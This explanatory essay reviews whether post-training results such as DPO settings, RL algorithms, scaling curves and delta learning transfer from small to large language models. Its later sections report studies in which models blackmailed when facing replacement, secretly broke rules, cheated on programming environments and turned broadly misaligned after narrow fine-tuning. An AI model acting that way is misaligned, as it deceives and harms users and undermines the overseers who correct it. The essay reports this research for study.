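Regret ranges from 0 (the best of the settings compared) to 1 (the worst). At both 0.6B and 1.7B, the best of the nine shared settings across all benchmarks was a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.01$. This setting was nearly the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret at 8B was only 0.29, even though 8B is further away in size. The exact figures for the larger models should be treated with some caution, because the paper names the same best shared setting for 8B and 14B but gives a regret of 0.03 for moving it from 8B to 4B and 0.25 for moving it from 14B to 4B.

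The researchers ranked all nine settings by chat quality at each model size. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B were similar, with a correlation of 0.70, as were those at 4B, 8B and 14B, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.82. But all six correlations between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones were negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. With only nine settings, a correlation needs to be about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so some of these could be due to chance.

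Unreliable judging might explain part of the pattern at 0.6B. At that size, the chat rankings from two judges, a Qwen model and Gemma 4 31B, had a correlation of −0.27. From 1.7B upwards the judges agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.90, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the reversal between 1.7B and 4B. Groups that tune on the smallest model to save money may be basing their choices on noise.

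### Other datasets and cheaper signals

The best setting could also depend on the dataset. The Tübingen group repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. At 0.6B, the same setting was best on both datasets. At 8B and 14B, the best setting on Dolci was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. The lowest learning rate and lowest $\beta$ worked best on Dolci, while the highest of each worked best on UltraFeedback.

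The number of updates, rather than the content of the two datasets, may explain the difference. One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 469 updates and one through Dolci about 2,031, so the shorter run may have needed larger updates. An experiment with equal numbers of updates could separate the two explanations. Researchers who copy settings from a paper that used another dataset face the same risk either way.

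Settings also did not transfer between model families of similar size. The rankings for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B had a correlation of −0.67 over all benchmarks, and those for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B had a correlation of −0.40.

Validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training, takes little compute to measure but did not reliably identify good settings. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53 over all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat, while a random choice would give about 0.5 if the scores were evenly spread. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

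Part of the problem is that the loss itself depends on $\beta$. In the earlier worked example, a gap of 5 between the log-ratios gave a loss of 0.47 at $\beta = 0.1$, but the same model has a loss of 0.67 at $\beta = 0.01$. Comparing only settings with the same $\beta$ did not solve the problem, as the correlation between loss and benchmark results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. In a preliminary search over a wider range of $\beta$, the setting with the lowest loss did better, with an average regret of 0.21 over all benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. So the loss may be useful for avoiding very bad settings but not for finding the best one.

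A short run of the target model predicted the final ranking of settings better than a full run of a smaller model. After about 30% of training, the ranking over all benchmarks had a correlation of 0.85 with the final ranking at 4B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the setting that led at this point also finished first. A developer can use this method on its own model, but a university group with only small models can't use it.

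These results also affect comparisons of methods. If a group tunes DPO at 1.7B and reuses the setting at 4B, DPO may be badly under-tuned at the larger size. Using the same setting for every method at every size can also skew the comparison, because that setting may suit one method at 3B and another at 7B. This could produce a ranking that reverses with size, like the one Li reported.

### Algorithms for tool-using agents

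*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares three reinforcement learning algorithms at three model sizes. In the task, TravelPlanner, a model plans a trip by searching a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, including the user's budget and commonsense rules such as not inventing a hotel. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models with SFT on 1,198 successful examples, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 new requests.

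One algorithm was GRPO. The other two add machinery to help the model find successful plans. DAPO discards groups of answers that all received the same reward, since GRPO can't learn from them. ARPO watches for moments when the model becomes uncertain and starts additional attempts from there. These are the success rates in percent:

| Algorithm | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 |
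| DAPO | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.4 |
| ARPO | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58.3 |

The elaborate algorithms lead plain GRPO by about 7 points at 1.5B, have no advantage at 3B, and trail by more than 4 points at 7B. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less help with exploration. They recommend plain GRPO for larger models, partly because each ARPO step took about 50% longer than a GRPO step at 7B.

The evidence that ARPO loses its advantage at 7B is stronger than the evidence that GRPO is better at that size. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If repeated training runs would vary by another 1.5 points, the difference between two algorithms has a standard error of about 3 points. ARPO's lead at 1.5B is then 2.5 standard errors, and GRPO's lead at 7B is 1.5. The gap between the algorithms changes by about 12 points from 1.5B to 7B, which is 2.8 times that change's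 own standard error.

However, the researchers changed the reward along with the model size. At 1.5B and 3B, a plan earned points only for meeting all the commonsense rules, all the user's constraints, or both. At 7B, it also earned partial credit for each requirement it met. With partial credit, the plans in a group seldom receive the same reward, so DAPO has little to discard and loses most of its purpose. Without partial credit, GRPO scored only 58.9% at 7B, about the same as DAPO and ARPO scored with it. Using the same reward at all three sizes would show how much of the reversal is due to size.

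The proposed reason is still plausible. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model earned some of the coarse reward on about 21% of attempts and the 3B model on about 32%, according to the published test scores. A model that seldom earns any reward will produce more groups from which GRPO learns nothing. But size matters here only because the same task is easier for larger models. Developers train their largest models on problems that those models often fail, and the additional machinery might help again there. The experiment didn't test this, because it used the same task for every model size.

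The best reward also changed with model size. A staged reward, which starts with partial credit and later counts only complete success, ranked first of four rewards at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B. Its leads at the two smaller sizes were under 2 points and could easily be noise. At 7B it was 5.8 points behind the reward that gives partial credit throughout.

### The sigmoid curve

Rankings can also change with the length of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compare whole curves of improvement instead of single scores. The group, mostly at Meta with partners at several universities, trained an 8B model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 updates, they measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. They describe the pass rate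 after an amount of computation $C$ as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. The numerator $A - R_0$ is therefore the most that training can add. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of that gain, because the denominator is then 2. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

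Speed and ceiling are separate, so a method that leads early can fall behind later. Suppose two methods both start at 30% and have $B = 1$. The faster one reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours and has a ceiling of 50%, while the slower one takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach its midpoint but has a ceiling of 60%.

| GPU-hours | Fast method (%) | Slow method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
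| 3,000 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 30,000 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

A paper that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would recommend the fast method, correctly for readers with the same budget and wrongly for a developer.

Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches slowed the 8B model's early progress but raised its performance ceiling. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, instead of about 14,000, had the same effects. University groups have reason to avoid both choices, because they cost more and look worse in a short experiment.

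The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. In a plain recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. GSPO and CISPO, which Lambert expects to matter less in small academic experiments, had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. The researchers then combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and removed them one at a time. Most removals left the ceiling about the same and mainly slowed training. Even DAPO's loss reached a similar ceiling, though it was slower and more sensitive to its clipping limit.

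A gain on a plain recipe can therefore disappear in a developer's recipe even when model size stays the same, and it can return in another model. The arithmetic fix hardly mattered in the complete recipe at 8B, but it helped with the same recipe on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model.

The experiments also tested Dr. GRPO's proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The researchers tried dividing by the standard deviation within each group, dividing by the standard deviation across the whole batch, and not dividing at all. All three performed about equally well.

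### Forecasts from early training

Khatri and colleagues tested whether the curve could predict later results by fitting it to the first part of a run and then letting the run continue. For the 8B model, they used data up to 50,000 GPU-hours to forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. For Scout, they used data up to 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast up to 45,000. In both cases, the later measurements lay close to the predicted curve.

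Three repeated runs of the recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The rule is sensible, although three runs are not many. With this threshold, the method can't detect a gain of 0.01.

The effect of doubling computation is easier to predict once a curve has begun to level off. In the invented example, the slow method gains only 0.8 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. Recognizing that the curve will level off, and where, is harder, and here the choice of formula mattered a great deal. When fitted to the same data from the 8B run, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the sigmoid predicted 64.5%. The run leveled off near 65%.

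The forecasts have other limits. The formula describes a fixed model and a fixed training set, so the researchers had to fit Scout's curve separately rather than derive it from the 8B model's. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A forecast also assumes that training stays stable, and a smooth curve cannot predict a breakdown like the one in the plain recipe after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers had become too long to finish.

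University runs may also be too short for the method. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early progress follows a different pattern. Plesner and colleagues' code experiments, also on an 8B model, took about 64 GPU-hours per run. The hardware and batches differed, so the predictable part won't begin at exactly the same point, but a 64-GPU-hour run probably ends before it.

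### Two curves through the same points

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the sigmoid against a simpler formula in which performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\mathrm{lin}} \log(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $B_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the slope, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the computation at which the line passes through $R_0$. The line has no ceiling. The Berkeley researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates and continued training to 350, which nearly doubled the computation.

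Over the first 200 updates, the straight line and the sigmoid were often nearly indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Their predictions then diverged. The scores of the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on both subjects levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the line increasingly overestimated them.

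The algebra shows why the early data can't decide. The sigmoid formula is the same as

$$R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\sigma\big(B \ln(C/C_{\mathrm{mid}})\big)$$

with the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model. Near zero, $\sigma(z)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. Around the midpoint, the sigmoid is therefore close to a straight line in $\ln C$ with slope $(A-R_0)B/4$. For the slow method in the invented example, the sigmoid and this line differ by at most 0.2 points between 1,500 and 6,000 GPU-hours. At 30,000 they differ by 5 points and at 100,000 by 12. No ordinary benchmark could detect the 0.2 points, yet a forecast depends on which curve is right.

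Cheng and colleagues also study a simplified model of how reinforcement learning shifts a language model between reasoning strategies. They prove that both formulas are good approximations in this setting over a limited range, which explains why each has fitted some researchers' data. They note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark, while other researchers have seen curves level off.

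Their result doesn't contradict that of Khatri and colleagues, who trained for much longer and saw their curve bend, but it does mean that a good fit to a short run is no evidence of a ceiling. Each training set had one run, so it is also unclear whether the choice of data or chance caused only one of the two models to level off. The forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics and for the average of all benchmarks, but less so for programming and planning. A developer that cares about a skill outside the training data should trust the forecasts less.

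### Repairing a small experiment

Small experiments sometimes fail to predict large-model results because of how they are designed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied a related problem in pretraining, where developers train small "proxy" models on several datasets to decide which one to use for a large model. Researchers usually train every proxy with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. But the team that trains the large model then tunes its settings to the chosen dataset, so the proxies don't compare the datasets under the conditions in which the large model will be trained.

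The group compared 23 datasets. With standard learning rates, the rankings from proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters correlated below 0.75 with those from a larger, individually tuned model. When the researchers set the learning rate well below the usual value, the correlations rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy, even though the proxies themselves learned less.

The explanation starts from what a single update does to the validation loss $\ell_{\mathrm{val}}$:

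$$\Delta \ell_{\mathrm{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\mathrm{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient on the training data, and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures whether the training data push the model in a useful direction. The second measures the damage from overshooting, and it matters mainly at high learning rates because it contains $\eta^2$.

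Suppose that the change in loss is $-3\eta + 20\eta^2$ for dataset A and $-2\eta + 5\eta^2$ for dataset B. At $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by 0.0195, so A looks better. At $\eta = 0.1$, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so the order reverses. A tuned large model can avoid much of the overshooting, so the ranking at $\eta = 0.01$ is more useful. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple type of network, but rely on the experiments for real language models.

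Using a tiny learning rate might also help university groups compare preference datasets, though this study did not test that. It would not help them compare some losses, such as DPO and IPO. At the start of training, when the gap $\Delta$ between the log-ratios is zero, the DPO loss changes with $\Delta$ at a rate of $-\beta/2$ and the IPO loss at a rate of $-1/\beta$. Each loss therefore pushes up the gap of every pair equally, and the two differ only in strength. With a tiny learning rate the gap stays near zero, so the two methods would remain almost identical and the experiment would not reveal how they differ.

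### The largest models tested

An older study reached much larger models. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. A method that helps a 9B model may therefore help a much larger one less.

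The reason for the decline is uncertain. The largest model was trained with a reward model a sixth of its size, which may have scored its better answers inaccurately. But gains also shrank with size under a 200B reward model. Another possible reason is that stronger models usually start with higher scores and have less room to improve. The study used learned reward models, so its result may not apply when a program checks the answers. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger Scout model surpassed the 8B model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. This shows that larger models can still benefit, but not that they gain more than smaller ones, because Scout may have started with a higher score.

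| Study | What the researchers tried to carry over | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | DPO settings, between sizes | 14B |
| Wu and colleagues | ranking of algorithms, between sizes | 7B |
| Khatri and colleagues | curve of improvement, to a longer run | 8B, and a mixture-of-experts model with 17B active |
| Cheng and colleagues | curve of improvement, to a longer run | 14B |
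| Wang and colleagues | ranking of pretraining datasets, between sizes | 1B |
| Hou and colleagues | gain from RLHF, between sizes | 200B |

The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 114 times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model in the DPO study. The largest model in that study is 23 times the size of the smallest, and settings went from best to nearly worst within that range. The gap between the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models is much smaller if one counts only the parameters that DeepSeek's model uses for each token, but none of these experiments shows which count matters for transfer.

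Researchers are therefore extrapolating if they apply the DPO settings to models above 14B, apply the agents' ranking of algorithms to models above 7B, or use the sigmoid to predict results at much more than two or three times the computation. None of the experiments tested whether a gain in one stage persists through the later stages of a developer's pipeline, such as DeepSeek's merging of specialists.

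## Findings that developers adopted or tested at larger scale

Some findings from small experiments have since been tested on larger models or in fuller pipelines. Developers adopted DPO for models far larger than those in the original paper. They also adopted a modified form of delta learning, a way of building preference pairs. OpenAI repeated a study of alignment pretraining with a larger model and found only part of the effect. Emergent misalignment was instead first found in a large commercial model, and later groups often failed to reproduce it in smaller ones.

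### DPO, from 6 to 405 billion parameters

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the Stanford paper that introduced DPO, tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to future work. Meta later used DPO to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions such as word limits.

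Meta gave no scores for this comparison, and academic comparisons from the same year had found PPO slightly better than DPO. The results may not conflict, because Meta didn't use DPO the way most papers do. In each round of training, it relied mainly on the newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. The answers in these pairs were therefore closer to what the model in training would write, which removes part of DPO's usual disadvantage. Meta also changed the training to keep the probability of chosen answers from falling. It set $\beta$ to 0.1, as many university papers do, but its learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was 25 times the best rate for chat in the Tübingen experiments with 14B models.

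Some developers still use DPO. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has a DPO stage at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a report on a much smaller model, describes a short DPO run between distillation and reinforcement learning. But Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage for five prominent models of 2026: DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Their summaries are brief and could omit a stage, for example in the training of specialist models. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still writes that developers of leading models use DPO and similar methods extensively.

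DPO therefore transferred to very large models as a workable way to train on preferences that takes little compute. It no longer seems to be central to the largest pipelines with public recipes. This is not evidence against the original finding, because developers replaced the whole sequence of stages around DPO.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. On this view, the improvement comes from the difference in quality, or delta, between the two answers.

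The researchers started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT, which solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems. A 3B Llama model, which solved 75.7%, wrote the chosen answers, and a 1B Llama model, which solved 44.4%, wrote the rejected ones. The researchers treated the larger model's answer as the better one, without using a judge to compare them. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%. According to the slides by Geng and Lambert, SFT on the 3B model's answers instead lowered the score to 70.3%, and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4%.

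In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, a 3B Llama model initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1. The pairs showed only that more headings were better, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

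They also proved that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a model's parameters point in the same direction as those of a perfect classifier, from 0 for a model that guesses to 1 for perfection. The central condition for the student to improve is

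$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the weaker one. The quantity $n$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own errors. Suppose that the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. The values of $\alpha$ are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the student improves if $n$ is below 0.12. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors barely overlap, so $n$ is usually close to zero. For a student that is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 0.007. Better students can therefore tolerate much less of this interference.

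In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 preference data with answers from two small Qwen models. The table shows the GSM8K score and the average over 11 benchmarks, both in percent.

| Preference data for the Tülu model | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 |
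| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best pair performed as well as data whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. However, the 3B Qwen model scored 63.1% on MATH, about twice the Tülu model's 31.2%, so the student may have learned some mathematics from a better teacher. The 1.5B Qwen model gives cleaner evidence on GSM8K, where it scored 66.2%. The student was almost ten points ahead of it before training and still gained 3.8 points.

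A difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers doesn't always improve the student. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger gaps generally helped more, up to a gap of about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But pairing the 72B model with the 14B or 32B model made the student worse. The researchers suspect that in those cases DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the student's own.

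### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used delta learning for Olmo 3. Geng and several colleagues from the original study worked at the institute, so this was not an independent test. However, Lambert reports that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, independently arrived at the same pairing, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

*Olmo 3* reports that the 32B model averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, compared with 70.3 for the model being trained, a 7B development version of the reasoning model. Further SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the 7B model's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers think the 7B model had already learned from better examples during its earlier SFT. The result supports the idea that contrast between answers can help when imitation no longer does. It doesn't test the more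 surprising claim that two weak models can improve a stronger one, because the 32B model was much stronger than the 7B model.

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers first tried to modernize the UltraFeedback procedure. They used a newer judge and better models to write the answers, but the result was no better than with their old data. They suspected that all the answers had become so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks:

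| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Old data from Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and better answers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Making the rejected answers worse helped, as the hypothesis predicts. The developers concluded that the two kinds of pairs complement each other, which may be right. Combining them scored 2.8 points higher on average than using delta pairs alone, but about two-thirds of that gain comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain is about one point.

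The developers also ran into problems that the original study had not dealt with. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so a model trained on delta pairs can learn to be wordy. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For conversations, the developers kept only pairs in which the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. Geng and Lambert recall that one version did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more when people used it, which they also traced to the length bias.

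The developers found no simple rule for the mix of prompts and chose it by comparing nine candidates. Adding more programming prompts, for example, lowered programming scores. More data stopped helping after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs on some benchmarks but not on others, so they also had to tune the size of the dataset.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for some of these problems. If the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts which answer is the chosen one. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that contain some feature, such as a bulleted list, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the chosen answer with an accuracy of

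$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%, a rule that picks the answer with a list, and guesses when both or neither have one, will pick the larger model's answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias, and DPO may teach the model being trained to write lists instead of better answers.

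Their experiments were much less favourable to delta learning than the original ones. They trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on an existing dataset with answers from many models, then on the same prompts with answers from only Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. All six improved on average with the existing dataset. With the Qwen3 answers, three got worse and the others stayed the same or improved much less. A 1B OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points from the existing dataset but lost 0.1 points on average with various single pairs of models. Drawing the answers from more models partly closed the gap for most of the models they tested, even without a judge.

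Geng and colleagues had found that data from a single pair of models matched the standard data for a 7B OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different prompts, pairs and starting models, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. The basic effect is well supported, but one pair of models does not reliably replace varied data. The Olmo 3 mixture doesn't rely on one pair alone.

### Gains that depend on the next stage

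The best model at one stage of a pipeline may not be the best starting point for the next. Geng and Lambert describe two SFT versions of Olmo 3. The one that scored lower before DPO was much better than the other afterward, so a researcher who compared only the SFT models would have picked the worse starting point for DPO. They give no scores, so the size of the reversal is unknown.

Limiting the length of answers had a similar delayed effect. It lowered Olmo 3's scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, where longer answers help. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the limit was better. The developers suggest this was because the 7B model had only about 8,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning, and a concise model could make better use of them.

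They also tested whether the reasoning model needed DPO before reinforcement learning. These are average scores for the 7B model on ten benchmarks, with one run for each combination:

| Stages | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The full sequence scored highest. But reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than directly after SFT (1.8 points), so its gains seem to overlap a little with DPO's. Differences this small could change with another run.

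A later stage can also undo an earlier gain. In the 32B reasoning model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 69.1% to 78.6%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 74.2%, and a longer run lowered it further to 69.1%, while scores in mathematics and instruction-following rose. The final win rate might have been even lower without DPO, but the developers don't report a run without it at this size. They too had to extrapolate from smaller experiments, because they lacked the time and computing power to choose the reinforcement learning data with the 32B model. They chose it with the 7B model and reused it.

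### Alignment pretraining

Language models learn from many texts about AI, including stories in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, tested whether such texts make models behave badly. Training on synthetic documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour, and training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced it. The effects persisted after SFT and DPO. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of the base model's training produced most of the benefit, which would make the method practical for developers.

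In March 2026, OpenAI published *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in which Korbak and colleagues tested a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

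The original result held on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories in the training documents. The copy trained on text about aligned AI chose the best-behaved options most often, and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI chose them least often. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook.

In seven chat tests, the content of the stories no longer made much difference. Both copies trained on stories did as well as the third copy or better, and they scored about the same as each other on five of the tests. In the other two, the copy trained on stories about aligned AI blackmailed less often in a scenario where it faced replacement, but the one trained on stories about misaligned AI scored higher on concern for human well-being.

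The averages did not differ significantly in the agentic tests, where models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The documents about aligned AI helped in a few scenarios and hurt in one other.

The original explanation, that models imitate the AI characters they read about, fits the multiple-choice results but not the chat results. The researchers hypothesise that documents of either kind make alignment more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning.

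OpenAI's result is strong evidence against assuming that this intervention will work in a developer's pipeline. It doesn't show why the effect shrank, because the model, its pretraining data and its post-training all differed from those in the original study. OpenAI also ran each condition only once. The test doesn't show whether alignment pretraining adds anything to ordinary safety training, since these models had none. OpenAI suggests trying other documents and adding them earlier.

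### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising dictators. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the model seemed to be responding to the apparent intent behind the code.

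The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, and even that rate is a serious change in a commercial model.

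Developers investigated the finding further. Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who identified features inside a model that could be used to reverse the misalignment. OpenAI also included tests for emergent misalignment in its study of alignment pretraining. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they gave a model information about how to cheat in some of the company's own programming environments, it learned to do so and became broadly misaligned. This made the problem relevant to developers' reinforcement learning as well as to training on deliberately bad data.

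In the largest replication so far, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new test prompts and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. Of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters never showed it.

Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment, but this is based on only 13 models and uses an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. Size can't fully explain the effect, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is as large as the chat version but showed a significant effect with only one seed. Still, a university group that tested insecure code only on small models would probably have missed the effect.

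Other training data can produce misalignment in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Nadaf's experiments with one 14B Qwen model show a similar contrast. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version for a security course, so the model did not show the difference between the two datasets that had been central in GPT-4o. In a separate experiment, narrow fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing a few directions from the model's internal activations during training reduced this to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour.

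Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the misalignment comes from training for too long. Of the seven open-weight model runs that became misaligned, five had an earlier checkpoint with at least 90% of the coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Stopping early looks like a useful precaution, though those checkpoints may have had misalignment too small for the test to detect.

Emergent misalignment is a well-established effect, but it has no established general rate because the rate changes with the model, the training data, the questions and the seed.

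### The cases that outsiders can't see

These four histories are weak evidence of how often university findings transfer, because a developer that tries a new loss and sees no gain usually won't report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers try 100 university methods and ten of them work. If they publish eight of the successes and three of the 90 failures, outsiders see eight successes in 11 attempts, or 73%, when the true rate is 10%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. OpenAI's post on alignment pretraining is valuable partly because it reports a mostly negative result, and the Olmo 3 developers also reported their failed update of the judge.

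Adoption is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers can keep a harmless change for years without learning whether it helps. For example, Olmo 3 follows Dr. GRPO in no longer dividing rewards by their standard deviation, although Khatri and colleagues found that this choice made little difference.

Of the two adopted methods, DPO needs no separate reward model and delta pairs need no judge, so either can be worth using even if it only matches the older method. The other two findings have been more useful as warnings and tests. For example, following the work on random rewards, Olmo 3's developers trained their base model with such rewards, saw no improvement, and took this as evidence that its training data did not contain the test questions. Concluding that simple methods transfer best would require knowing how many equally simple ones developers tried and dropped.

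## How publication incentives select results

University groups, like developers, publish only part of what they try. Conferences reward new methods that beat old ones, so researchers have reason to report the runs that went well and to stop improving the baseline once their own method is ahead. Either practice inflates published gains, even if nobody cheats. There is good evidence from another field that this happens on a large scale, but little direct evidence from post-training.

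### The best of twenty

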